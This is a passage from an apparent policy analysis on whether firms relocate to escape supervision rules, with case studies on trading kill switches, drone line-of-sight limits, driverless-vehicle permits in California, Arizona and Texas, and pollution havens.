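The study covers only four months and measures trading costs, not the number of accidents. It also examines automatic credit checks rather than kill switches. Europe's kill-switch requirement is much harder to assess because it took effect on the same day as the rest of MiFID II, which changed European markets in many other ways. No comparable study appears to isolate the requirement's effect.

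### Did the traders go somewhere else?

If firms had escaped the American rule by moving, trading should have risen somewhere else. The appendix includes a comparison with Canada, where the rule did not apply. After the November date, the average number of daily quotes per stock fell by about 18,500 in a group of small and medium-sized American companies and rose by about 3,400 in similar Canadian ones. At first sight, this looks like a shift across the border.

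It is weak evidence of one, though. The Canadian comparison group left out companies whose shares trade in both countries, because the rule could have affected them. Those are the shares in which a trader could most easily have switched from New York to Toronto. The number of trades in the Canadian group hardly changed, which helps to show that the fall in American trading was not part of a general decline, but does not show where the displaced traders went.

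Few trading firms probably gained by relocating. A Chicago firm that moved to Singapore would still have to send its orders for American shares through a broker with access to an American market, and that broker would make the same checks. The firm would also be farther from the exchange's computers, which would delay its orders in a business where microseconds matter.

The broker could not easily leave either. Customers needed it for its exchange membership, and the exchange could admit only registered brokers. The SEC had placed the duty on firms that every order had to pass through and that regulators already supervised. Companies that rent out computing power may be in a similar position for AI.

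Traders could also avoid the market access rule without relocating, because it covers securities but not futures. A trader could stop buying a fund that follows an index of American shares and instead buy futures on the same index, which rise and fall with the fund. That would be regulatory arbitrage by product. But futures customers already faced limits set by exchanges and by the firms that guaranteed their trades, so traders who switched would have gained less than a comparison of the SEC's rule with the abandoned Regulation AT implies.

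Cryptocurrency markets are the best test of whether this approach depends on the product. Shares in an American company trade mainly on American exchanges, while an exchange in almost any country can offer Bitcoin. Many crypto exchanges also let customers connect directly, without a broker, so the exchange, which earns a fee on every trade, is often the only company that can check the orders.

The exchange FTX, which moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, advertised an automatic system that closed customers' positions before their losses grew too large. American authorities found that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. The system worked on ordinary customers, but FTX had a reason to switch it off for its most important one. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud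 a year later.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, provides clearer evidence of arbitrage. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Prosecutors said that it had kept valuable American customers while claiming to exclude them, in part by encouraging some to hide where they were based. The case shows that customers and an exchange can evade a national rule together when the product is available everywhere and both profit. It doesn't show that traders went to Binance to avoid kill switches or pre-trade controls, because the rules it broke concerned money laundering, sanctions and registration.

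The American authorities took action against both companies only after years of trading. A stockbroker that let unchecked orders through risked losing access to the only markets where its customers could trade most of the shares they wanted, but a crypto trader who lost access to one exchange could open an account at another the same day.

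## Did the line-of-sight rule drive drone delivery trials out of the United States?

A company that delivers parcels by drone in Dallas has to follow American aviation rules, but it can test its drones in almost any country with open land and a willing regulator. In 2014 and 2015, Amazon flew prototypes in Britain and Canada while it waited for permission to fly them outdoors in the United States.

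Amazon's main complaint in the United States was how long approval took. American rules required someone to watch each drone throughout its flight, but Amazon had offered to meet that requirement. The requirement mattered more in Amazon's later British tests. People who think regulation drives innovation abroad often cite this episode.

### What it costs to keep a drone in sight

A drone is within visual line of sight if someone on the ground can see it without binoculars or a camera. That person watches for other aircraft and for people below, and steers or lands the drone if something goes wrong. This is strict supervision because it takes someone's full attention for the whole flight. In February 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed rules that also required one pilot per drone, according to SupplyChainBrain.

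The duty also limits range. If a small drone is visible from half a mile away, it can serve about 0.8 square miles from one launch site. Amazon's policy chief told senators that the company wanted its drones to fly 10 miles or more (Misener (2015), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). A 10-mile range covers about 314 square miles, 400 times as much.

The labour cost estimate uses invented figures of $30 an hour for each worker and 15 minutes for each delivery, including checks before take-off. It leaves out the drone, its maintenance and the staff who load it.

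| Arrangement | Labour cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| A pilot and an observer watch one drone | $15.00 |
| A pilot watches one drone alone | $7.50 |
| One person supervises 20 drones from a control room | $0.38 |

A van driver on the same wage who drops off 15 parcels an hour costs $2 per parcel. The labour of a pilot watching a single drone is enough to make the drone more expensive than the van. If one person supervised 20 drones, even a 40-minute trip would cost only $1 in labour.

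The crew also costs money while it waits for orders. At 2,000 households per square mile, the half-mile circle contains about 1,600. If one household in a hundred orders something each day, a pilot and an observer make 16 deliveries in a 12-hour shift, and the crew costs $45 per delivery.

The rule would therefore make a delivery business almost impossible, but it adds little to the cost of early tests, which involve few flights that engineers want to watch anyway. If its cost had driven companies away, they should have kept testing in the United States and started delivering somewhere else, but Amazon initially did the reverse.

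### Why Amazon's first tests went abroad

Amazon asked the FAA in July 2014 for permission to test its delivery drones outdoors near Seattle, where it had its laboratory. In the petition, which is attached to the exemption letter that the FAA (2015) sent, Amazon volunteered for both a supervision duty and a shutdown duty. It offered to keep every drone within sight of an operator or observer, below 400 feet and over its own isolated land. The observer would always have a button within reach that reduced the drone's power and forced a controlled landing, using hardware separate from the flight controls.

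It objected that hobbyists could already fly similar drones with fewer precautions, while a commercial company had to test indoors or abroad. It also wanted to avoid applying for a new certificate whenever its engineers changed the design.

By December, Amazon was still waiting for FAA approval. When the FAA asked how drone delivery would serve the public interest, Misener warned that without approval the company would have to keep expanding its drone research abroad, according to Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014). He added that Amazon would rather test in the United States. The company had already begun outdoor tests in Britain, as KNKX's *Frustrated Amazon Ponders Taking Drone Delivery Testing Abroad* reported.

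The FAA issued Amazon an experimental certificate on 19 March 2015. *Amazon Gets Experimental Airworthiness Certificate* (sUAS News, 2015) reports that flights required daylight, good weather, and a licensed pilot, and that both the pilot and an observer had to keep the drone in sight. The certificate covered only one model, which Amazon had stopped using while it waited for approval. Misener told senators five days after the certificate was issued that Amazon was already testing newer designs abroad, where no country had made it wait more than a month or two.

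Some of those tests took place in British Columbia, at a site 2,000 feet from the American border. The Guardian's *Amazon tests delivery drones at secret Canada site after US frustration* (2015) revealed the site on 30 March and reported that Canada had taken three weeks to license Amazon's whole fleet to fly within a designated area. The FAA wanted a 23-page application, a review of 75 more pages, a four-hour presentation and a site visit.

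The FAA granted the exemption on 8 April, nine months after the petition, but still required a new or amended petition for any other aircraft. Amazon applied the same day to add more aircraft, and the FAA partly granted that request on 28 October, more than six months later. An engineering team that changes its drone every few weeks can't work at that pace, whether or not someone has to watch the flights.

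Canada also had a line-of-sight rule, so avoiding the American one is unlikely to have been the main reason for going there. Gerald Dillingham of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared five countries at the March hearing. His table, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), shows that ordinary regulations in Canada, France and Britain did not allow flights beyond line of sight either, although officials could make exceptions. He also reported that easier access to foreign airspace had attracted American companies that wanted to avoid the FAA's administrative requirements. One American test site had found a foreign partner, and approval there took 10 days.

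The FAA replied that the United States has the world's most complex airspace and far more small private aircraft than other countries. That is a fair defence of caution in general, but a weaker one for this site, because air traffic there can't have differed much from traffic just across the border, 2,000 feet away. Misener made a similar point to The Guardian about the rural parts of Washington State where Amazon had hoped to fly.

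Some of the evidence for a wider exodus is less convincing. The Guardian contrasted 48 American approvals, which it described as permits for outdoor testing, with the 1,672 commercial drone certificates that Canada issued in 2014. But the GAO describes the same 48 as exemptions for commercial flying in general, and the FAA had only begun accepting applications for them in September 2014. Neither figure shows how many companies moved their tests. A Canadian lawyer told The Guardian that several American firms had asked about opportunities in Canada, but firms can easily enquire without moving.

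### The British tests of 2016

Britain made a more valuable offer in July 2016, when its government allowed Amazon to test flights beyond line of sight in rural and suburban areas, sensors for avoiding obstacles, and flights in which one person operated several drones. These changes cut the labour cost in the table from $7.50 to 38 cents.

Rash (2016), in *Amazon Wins Approval to Test Delivery Drones in UK*, noted that the United States then prohibited flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA had just completed Part 107, its general rule for small drones, which took effect that August and kept the line-of-sight requirement. The FAA could waive the requirement for some purposes, but not for carrying other people's goods for payment. Unlike the Canadian tests, the British ones would have been hard to run in the United States even with prompt paperwork, so the line-of-sight rule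 probably influenced where Amazon held them.

The line-of-sight rule did not stop all drone deliveries in the United States. Days before Amazon's announcement, the start-up Flirtey completed the first FAA-approved home drone delivery, according to *Amazon Prime Air Drone Delivery Tests Coming to UK* (Crowe, 2016).

Amazon made its first British drone delivery to a customer near Cambridge in December 2016. Permission to test moved jobs to Britain for several years, but the trial never became a regular service. By 2021 the company had closed part of its British drone operation, cutting more than 100 jobs.

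Amazon could not have moved its drone delivery service abroad in 2015. Misener told the senators that no country where Amazon had distribution facilities yet allowed commercial drone deliveries. Britain and Canada were competing only to host the research.

### Why Wing went to Australia and Zipline to Rwanda

Google revealed in August 2014 that it had been testing delivery drones on farms in Queensland, Australia. The project later became Wing, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Google said it had chosen Australia partly because of the country's progressive drone rules.

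Australia's rules were looser. According to the GAO, they did not specifically address flights beyond line of sight, and official guidance allowed such flights in certain circumstances. Australia had regulated commercial drones since 2002 and had certified more than 180 operators by the end of 2014. Wing used this head start to build a delivery service, and Australian regulators approved its regular deliveries in the suburbs of Canberra in April 2019, after trials in which some residents complained about the noise.

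Wing's case is stronger evidence of arbitrage than anything Amazon did, because Wing found paying customers in Australia, where the rule was laxer. But the FAA certified Wing as an air carrier the same month, and Wing began regular deliveries in Christiansburg, Virginia, in October, about six months after it did in Australia. Wing also kept its headquarters in California.

Zipline, another Californian company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016. Its drones flew far beyond anyone's sight, and it would have struggled to get permission for such flights in the United States. But unlike an American suburb, Rwanda also had slow roads, hospitals that needed blood urgently and could not store much of it, and a government willing to pay for a national service.

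Zipline would probably have gone to Rwanda even if the FAA had been more flexible. It needed Rwanda's permission to operate there, but the customer was the stronger reason to choose the country. Zipline, too, kept its engineering in California.

### What came back to the United States

All three companies now deliver in the United States. The FAA gradually allowed exceptions to the line-of-sight rule, so none of them had to wait for Congress or the FAA to abolish it.

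| Company | Early flights abroad | US air carrier certificate | Start of US deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Australia, 2014 | April 2019 | Virginia, October 2019 |
| Amazon | Britain and Canada, 2014–15 | August 2020 | California and Texas, December 2022 |
| Zipline | Rwanda, 2016 | June 2022 | North Carolina, 2020, under a waiver |

The certificates come under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines. A drone company also needs exemptions from requirements that make no sense without a crew on board, such as keeping the flight manual in the aircraft. At first the FAA often still required observers along the route, so companies could fly farther but saved little labour. From 2023 it let several companies fly without observers, including Amazon in May 2024.

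The FAA also ran programmes to learn from trials in the United States. One lasted from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, reports that the second phase of a successor, BEYOND, will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

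Case-by-case approval is a poor way to level the playing field. Every delivery company faced the same line-of-sight rule, but each got its exceptions at a different time, and a rival with fewer lawyers might never have got them. Wing received its air carrier certificate 16 months before Amazon and started regular American deliveries three years earlier than Amazon did.

Wing's lead also weakens Amazon's claim that the regulator was holding it back. Misener told a congressional hearing in 2015 that Amazon's technology would be ready by the time any regulations were, according to The Robot Report. Wing started much sooner under the same regulator, so Amazon's delay must have had other causes too, probably including problems with its own drones.

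### What would replace constant watching

A general rule for flights beyond line of sight is now close. The FAA proposed one, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost a year after the date Congress had set. The White House began its final review on 10 July 2026 and had not finished by 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule is legally due by 7 December, and the FAA did not appear to have published it by 5 December.

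Under the proposal, drones would fly without a pilot steering or watching each one. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor the drones and intervene when necessary. Coordinators would mostly rely on commands such as "hold position," "return" or "land," which the drone would carry out by itself. One coordinator could oversee several drones, and a company with a basic delivery permit could operate up to 100.

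This is still a supervision duty, but it is closer to the one for trading algorithms, where staff monitor alerts rather than approve each order. It also makes token oversight possible. If each of 20 drones needs one minute of attention an hour, a coordinator is busy for a third of the time. But in a sudden storm all 20 may need attention at once, and a coordinator who can't respond to most of them isn't really supervising them. The number of drones per person therefore matters as much as the requirement to have a person.

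The proposal would also change which aircraft must give way. Amazon's 2015 exemption required its drones to yield to all aircraft with people on board. Under Part 108, an aircraft that did not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. According to Ryan, the proposal would make exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

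The drone companies argue that a drone can avoid an aircraft much more reliably if the aircraft transmits its position. Private pilots can reply that it's hard to yield to a small drone they may not see. Crop-spraying pilots made a related objection to Amazon's petition in 2014. They work at low altitude and depend on other pilots to see and avoid them.

Both sides have a point, but the proposal would shift some of the cost of avoiding collisions from the drone company to people who gain nothing from its deliveries, because a pilot who doesn't want to yield to drones would have to buy a transmitter. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and the GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and other aircraft.

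Even if the rule is published, companies will still need permits or certificates under it. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard the rule as a starting point for flying at commercial scale.

### Safety, and whether leaving changed the rule

No published study appears to compare the safety of the foreign tests with that of similar tests under American supervision. Amazon's best-known accidents happened in the United States, where it later did most of its flying. One of its test drones crashed in Oregon in 2021 and started a brush fire that burned more than 20 acres. In October 2025, two of its delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona, one after the other.

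A nearby observer might have prevented the crane accident by noticing the crane, or at least stopped the second drone after seeing the first one crash. But a company could get much of that protection more cheaply, for example with better sensors or a system that automatically halts other flights on the route after a crash. Two accidents don't show that beyond-line-of-sight flights are more dangerous overall, especially if those flights replace car journeys.

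Amazon's departure may have sped up its FAA approval. On the day of the March 2015 hearing, the FAA announced that companies with exemptions could fly below 200 feet without getting separate approval for each location. Amazon received its own exemption nine days after The Guardian revealed the Canadian site. The timing is suggestive, but the FAA had been working on Amazon's petition for months, and the new policy applied to every company with an exemption. Senators were also pressing the agency on behalf of farmers and others who had not gone abroad.

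The line-of-sight rule itself changed little. At the same hearing, the FAA's Margaret Gilligan told senators that the agency would focus next on flights beyond line of sight and that she expected technical standards within "the next year or so". The FAA took more than ten years to propose a general rule for such flights. By then, Amazon, Wing and Zipline had all been delivering in the United States for at least two and a half years.

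## Did rules on human drivers move driverless cars and trucks between states?

American states offer a cleaner test of whether companies move to avoid rules than the countries where Amazon flew its drones. The states share a currency and federal standards for building vehicles, but each decides who or what may drive on its roads. A company that dislikes one state's rules can truck its cars to a neighboring state overnight.

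The passengers and warehouses that driverless vehicles serve don't move to another state to follow them, so state driving rules should influence where companies test more than where they do business.

### Safety drivers, remote staff and permits

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when it makes a mistake. Requiring one is an expensive form of supervision because it occupies one person per vehicle for the whole trip. Remote assistance is cheaper because one assistant can serve many cars. When a car meets a blocked lane, for example, an assistant in an office advises it, and the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers the car from a distance. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now sets training standards for remote assistants and remote drivers, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,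 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California requires companies to go through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Under the 2026 rules, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles in each of the first two stages. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. When emergency officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave, which is close to a shutdown duty.

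Arizona required much less. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order called for pilot programmes "regardless of whether the operator is physically present in the vehicle", Harris reported in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*. Someone had to be able to direct the car if necessary, from inside it or elsewhere, but companies didn't have to apply for permission.

### The permit that Uber refused

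On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. Each car carried a person in the driver's seat who could take over and a second person who watched the system. This was more human supervision than a safety-driver rule would require. But Uber did not have a state testing permit, which cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*.

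The DMV's chief counsel wrote to Uber the same day, in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). Permit holders had to show that they could pay for any damage and had trained their test drivers. They also had to report collisions and each time someone had to disengage the technology for safety reasons. Twenty companies had accepted these terms, for 130 cars and more than 480 drivers. The counsel added that Uber's launch would have been legal with a permit.

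Uber replied that the permit rules did not apply, because cars that need a human monitor are not "autonomous". This attempt at regulatory arbitrage by category, which used the presence of a driver to escape the duty to report, failed within a week. The California Attorney General (2016) demanded on 16 December that Uber remove the cars immediately. On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). It said it had issued them improperly because the paperwork did not mark the cars as test vehicles. *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (Etopia News, 2016) reports that the department still offered Uber a permit and said that issuing one could take less than 72 hours.

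Uber's cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning. The company had warned that it might go somewhere with friendlier rules, according to KQED's *Uber to State*, and unlike most companies that make such threats, it did. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) cited the lack of special permits as one reason the state was "an ideal place" for such tests.

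Uber moved to a state with a laxer rule a day after California enforced its stricter one. But neither the cost of human oversight nor the $150 fee and three-day wait can have been the reason. Uber may have cared more about the reports, which California publishes, because rivals and journalists could have used them to count how often a person had to take control. It may also have wanted to win the argument over the definition.

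Uber did not exchange California for Arizona, either. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, quoted the company as "expanding" its work in Arizona, where it had formed a partnership with the state university's optics college a year earlier. In March 2017, Uber took out the California permit after all. By January 2019, the California DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver, three times the number of companies that held one when Uber left. Permits don't measure how much a company drives, but this increase is inconsistent with an exodus from California.

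### What investigators found after the crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

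The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent a crash, even though hard braking would have made the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for about five seconds, while the car travelled roughly 300 feet, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

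The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive person would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, and its findings about the company are the more useful ones for anyone designing a supervision duty:

- In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, a change that let it put more cars on the road.
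- A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash.
- Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained the others.

People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and faulted Uber for doing too little to counter it. Arizona required only that someone be able to direct the car, so having a trained person in the seat formally met the rule, even though the oversight was token in practice.

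Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing also contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, after Uber had already stopped them itself. More than a year and a half later, the state had added no requirements, and any other company could still test as Uber had.

Herzberg might still have died if Uber had stayed under California's rules. California required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, but it did not require two, and Uber had trained this operator for about three weeks and banned phones. The NTSB wanted a more specific requirement that companies explain in an application how they will deal with inattentive operators, and that experts review it before testing starts.

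Pennsylvania, where Uber had also tested without state guidance, introduced a voluntary testing permit in July 2018. Its officials said the Tempe crash had shaped their approach. To test above 25 mph under the permit, a company needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for the driver. All six companies testing in the state applied, and all six put two people in each car. Officials thought the companies valued the state's approval. The companies may also have expected a compulsory rule if they didn't apply.

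### Why driverless trucks went to Texas

California's rules were stricter for trucks. Until 2026, the state did not let companies test self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on public roads, even with a safety driver. Kodiak, a truck company based in Mountain View, could not legally test on the roads outside its office. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* notes that many Californian companies had to test in states such as Texas.

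In 2023, Governor Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in every heavy self-driving vehicle. He vetoed a similar bill, Assembly Bill 2286, the following year. The vetoes did not allow these vehicles onto the roads, because the DMV's exclusion stayed in place.

Texas had allowed vehicles with nobody on board since 2017. In the spring of 2025, Aurora, a self-driving truck company from Pittsburgh, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston. Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, and *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives a total of 440,000 by June. The company expects to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026). Texas has become slightly stricter since 2026,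 when it began requiring commercial operators to have a state authorisation, which rests largely on their own statements that they meet the conditions.

Aurora's route from Fort Worth to El Paso shows how customer demand affects where driverless trucks run. The route is about 600 miles long and hard to staff, according to Trucking Dive (2025). At an average of 50 mph, the trip takes 12 hours, but federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours of driving per shift. A driverless truck needs no overnight stop, so it is worth more to customers on this route than on a short one.

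Texas did not require a driver, but Aurora's first driverless trucks still carried an observer at first because PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for one. Arizona Technology Council's *Aurora expands driverless trucking service* (2025) describes Aurora's plan to haul freight without this "partner-requested observer" on a different make of truck in 2026. A supplier with a reputation to protect can therefore insist on a human presence that the law does not require, although an observer who isn't there to drive does not replace a safety driver.

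### What changed when California opened its roads

California lifted its exclusion on 28 April 2026. A truck company must now complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service. Only 200,000 of those million miles have to be in California, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), so a company can drive the rest in a state with fewer rules. The company must also submit a safety case (a documented argument that its system is safe) covering at least 14 areas.

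The 500,000 miles with a safety driver that the permit requires would take 10,000 hours at 50 mph and cost $400,000 in wages at $40 an hour. A permanent driver requirement would cost far more. The same wage adds 80 cents to every mile, or $16 million a year for 200 trucks that each cover 100,000 miles. The vetoed bills would have kept that cost in place for years, while companies pay for the permit's safety drivers once. Delay may hurt companies more than wages do, since changes to an approved system can trigger new mileage and paperwork.

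*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that by mid-August the DMV had issued its first permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, and that Kodiak already had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its own office. Every truck still has a safety driver. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued on 5 August to have the rules repealed, arguing that the DMV avoided a required study of the economic effects and failed to weigh the danger to other road users.

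The speed of the response suggests that the exclusion had kept trucks out, but it is much weaker evidence of how many will come. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told FreightWaves not to expect a rush, because setting up in a new state takes heavy investment. The industry was still centred in Texas.

### Customers, weather, talent or rules?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took the safety driver out of some cars near Phoenix in late 2017, when California did not yet allow it, and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. San Francisco did not get full paid service until 2023. Arizona's rules probably explain part of that lead, but not all of it. Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, but the NTSB found that the company still had not used the permit a year later. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive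 than Phoenix's.

California then overtook Arizona despite its stricter permits. In November 2025, Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles, compared with 500 in Phoenix. The gap is smaller relative to population, at roughly 130 cars per million people in the Bay Area and 100 in greater Phoenix. Still, there is little sign that the permits drove the business away.

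Even Uber has come back to California, where its partner Nuro chose the Bay Area as the first market for their joint robotaxi, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous self driving vehicle news* (2026). Tests without a safety driver began there in November 2026, and a public service should follow in early 2027, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

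Weather explains little of this. Snow may keep companies out of Minnesota, but it can't explain a choice between California, Arizona and Texas. Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). A company choosing a location for its weather would have done better in much of California.

Talent mostly determines where companies base their engineers. Waymo and Kodiak kept their headquarters in Mountain View while their vehicles ran in other states, because software is easy to send. Uber's centre in Tempe employed 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors, jobs that a company can fill in most large cities.

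The remaining explanations are customers and rules, and comparing cars with trucks inside California helps separate them. Both had the same weather and the same pool of engineers. The state also has plenty of freight, including the country's busiest pair of container ports, at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Yet robotaxis multiplied under a demanding permit, while a ban kept driverless trucks out. Robotaxi companies met the permit's demands to reach valuable customers, but truck companies had no legal way to reach theirs with driverless trucks.

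Neither case isolates the effect of simply requiring a human driver. Pennsylvania is a closer test. Its vehicle code required a driver in every vehicle until 2023, when a new law began to allow driverless operation. Aurora, which has its headquarters in Pittsburgh, could then have launched in its home state. Two years later it launched in Texas instead, where it had tested for years and its customers needed freight hauled on long, flat routes.

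## How often do firms relocate when safety and environmental rules tighten?

Aurora's choice of Texas is a single decision, and access to customers explains it about as well as regulation does. Pollution rules provide many more cases to study. The United States has surveyed factories about their pollution-control spending since the 1970s, so economists can compare hundreds of industries whose costs rose by different amounts.

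According to the pollution haven hypothesis, dirty production shifts to laxer countries when one country tightens its environmental rules. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* describes how people used the hypothesis in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement to predict an environmental disaster in Mexico and a jobs disaster in its partner countries. Limits on factory emissions are location-based rules, so a firm can escape them by moving abroad.

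### Why early studies found so little

Most early studies compared industries or places at a single point in time. They found little sign of pollution havens, and a few even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) showed how comparing imports from countries with strict and lax rules can mislead. Between 1977 and 1986, the United States tended to import the products of clean industries from Mexico and those of polluting industries from Canada, even though Canada presumably had stricter rules. The likely reason is that Canada had the natural resources many polluting industries need, such as wood for pulp mills, while Mexico had cheap labour, which suits cleaner industries. These advantages hide any effect of regulation.

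Levinson and Taylor therefore looked at changes over time. Canada's forests were there throughout the period, so they cannot explain why imports rose faster in some industries than in others. Net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries rose most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most, although the simplest comparison was statistically significant only for Canada.

Measured costs can also fall when a rule gets stricter. Suppose a sector contains a dirty industry that spends 10% of its value added on pollution control and an equally large clean one that spends 1%, for an average of 5.5%. A new rule raises the dirty industry's share to 12%, and half of that industry moves abroad. The sector's average falls to about 4.7%, so a researcher would see imports rise while measured costs fell.

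To get around this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's costs from conditions in the states where it operated, including incomes and pollution from other industries. They found that a 1% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the rise in costs over the whole period added $14 million to net imports from Mexico, while two-way trade grew by $154 million. The figures for Canada were $79 million and $601 million. Regulation accounted for roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. Other reasonable ways of predicting costs gave estimates for Mexico from about half to twice as large, but in all of them higher costs increased net imports.

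These figures do not count relocations, because net imports rise both when an American firm opens a factory in Mexico (regulatory arbitrage) and when a Mexican rival takes its customers (the competitive penalty). *Pollution Havens* (2022) adds that such studies do not consider where foreign production or pollution increased.

### How a lead standard moved battery recycling to Mexico

*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) tracks the movement of car battery recycling from the United States to Mexico. Recycling plants recover the lead from batteries and release some of it into the air. In January 2009, the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air by 90%, from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

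American plants could comply by filtering their exhaust and enclosing dusty work areas. Burr and colleagues, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, estimated that compliance would cost 14 plants a total of $9.6 million a year, or about $690,000 per plant. That is roughly $9 per tonne of recycled lead, at a time when lead sold for around $2,000 a tonne. Older plants probably faced much higher costs than the average, but the average suggests that a rule can move work abroad without being ruinous.

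Airborne lead near the affected American plants fell by 44%. Some of the improvement probably came from cleaner equipment, but some of the work also left:

- Exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014, after four years with little change.
- Of the 15 American recycling plants operating in 2007, only 10 were still open at the end of 2014. Lead output from recycling fell by 13% over the same period, even though one large new plant opened.
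- Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62% in the previous five years. In similar Mexican industries it fell by about 2%.

Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City, so Tanaka and colleagues looked at birth weights. They compared babies of mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with those of mothers living two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kg rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. The increase was concentrated in Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families. In those hospitals the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%, or about one extra underweight baby in every 21 births.

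The evidence that recycling moved is stronger than the evidence on how much harm it did. The effect on births appeared in 2009 and did not grow afterwards, although battery exports kept rising for years. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that public pressure on the plants may have reduced the harm later. The production figures also come from only 8 plants in 2003 and 15 in 2013.

### Is battery recycling typical?

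The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2020 stated that polluters had not moved to developing countries. Tanaka and colleagues present their case as a counterexample but say it may be unusual. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the research in 2017 in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. Most studies of trade had found that tighter rules increase imports of dirty goods, but the effects were small, concentrated in a few industries, and less important than transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers. The evidence on foreign investment was inconclusive.

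Effects within a country can be much larger. One study in the review, by List and colleagues, found that New York counties under strict air-quality rules attracted 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. Levinson had found no systematic effect when he compared whole states. A firm that moves to the next county can keep its customers and many of its workers, so a difference in rules is more likely to determine where it locates.

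Enforcement may matter more than the wording of a rule. According to the same review, Kellenberg found that American multinationals expanded production in countries with weak enforcement of environmental rules, rather than in those with weak written rules.

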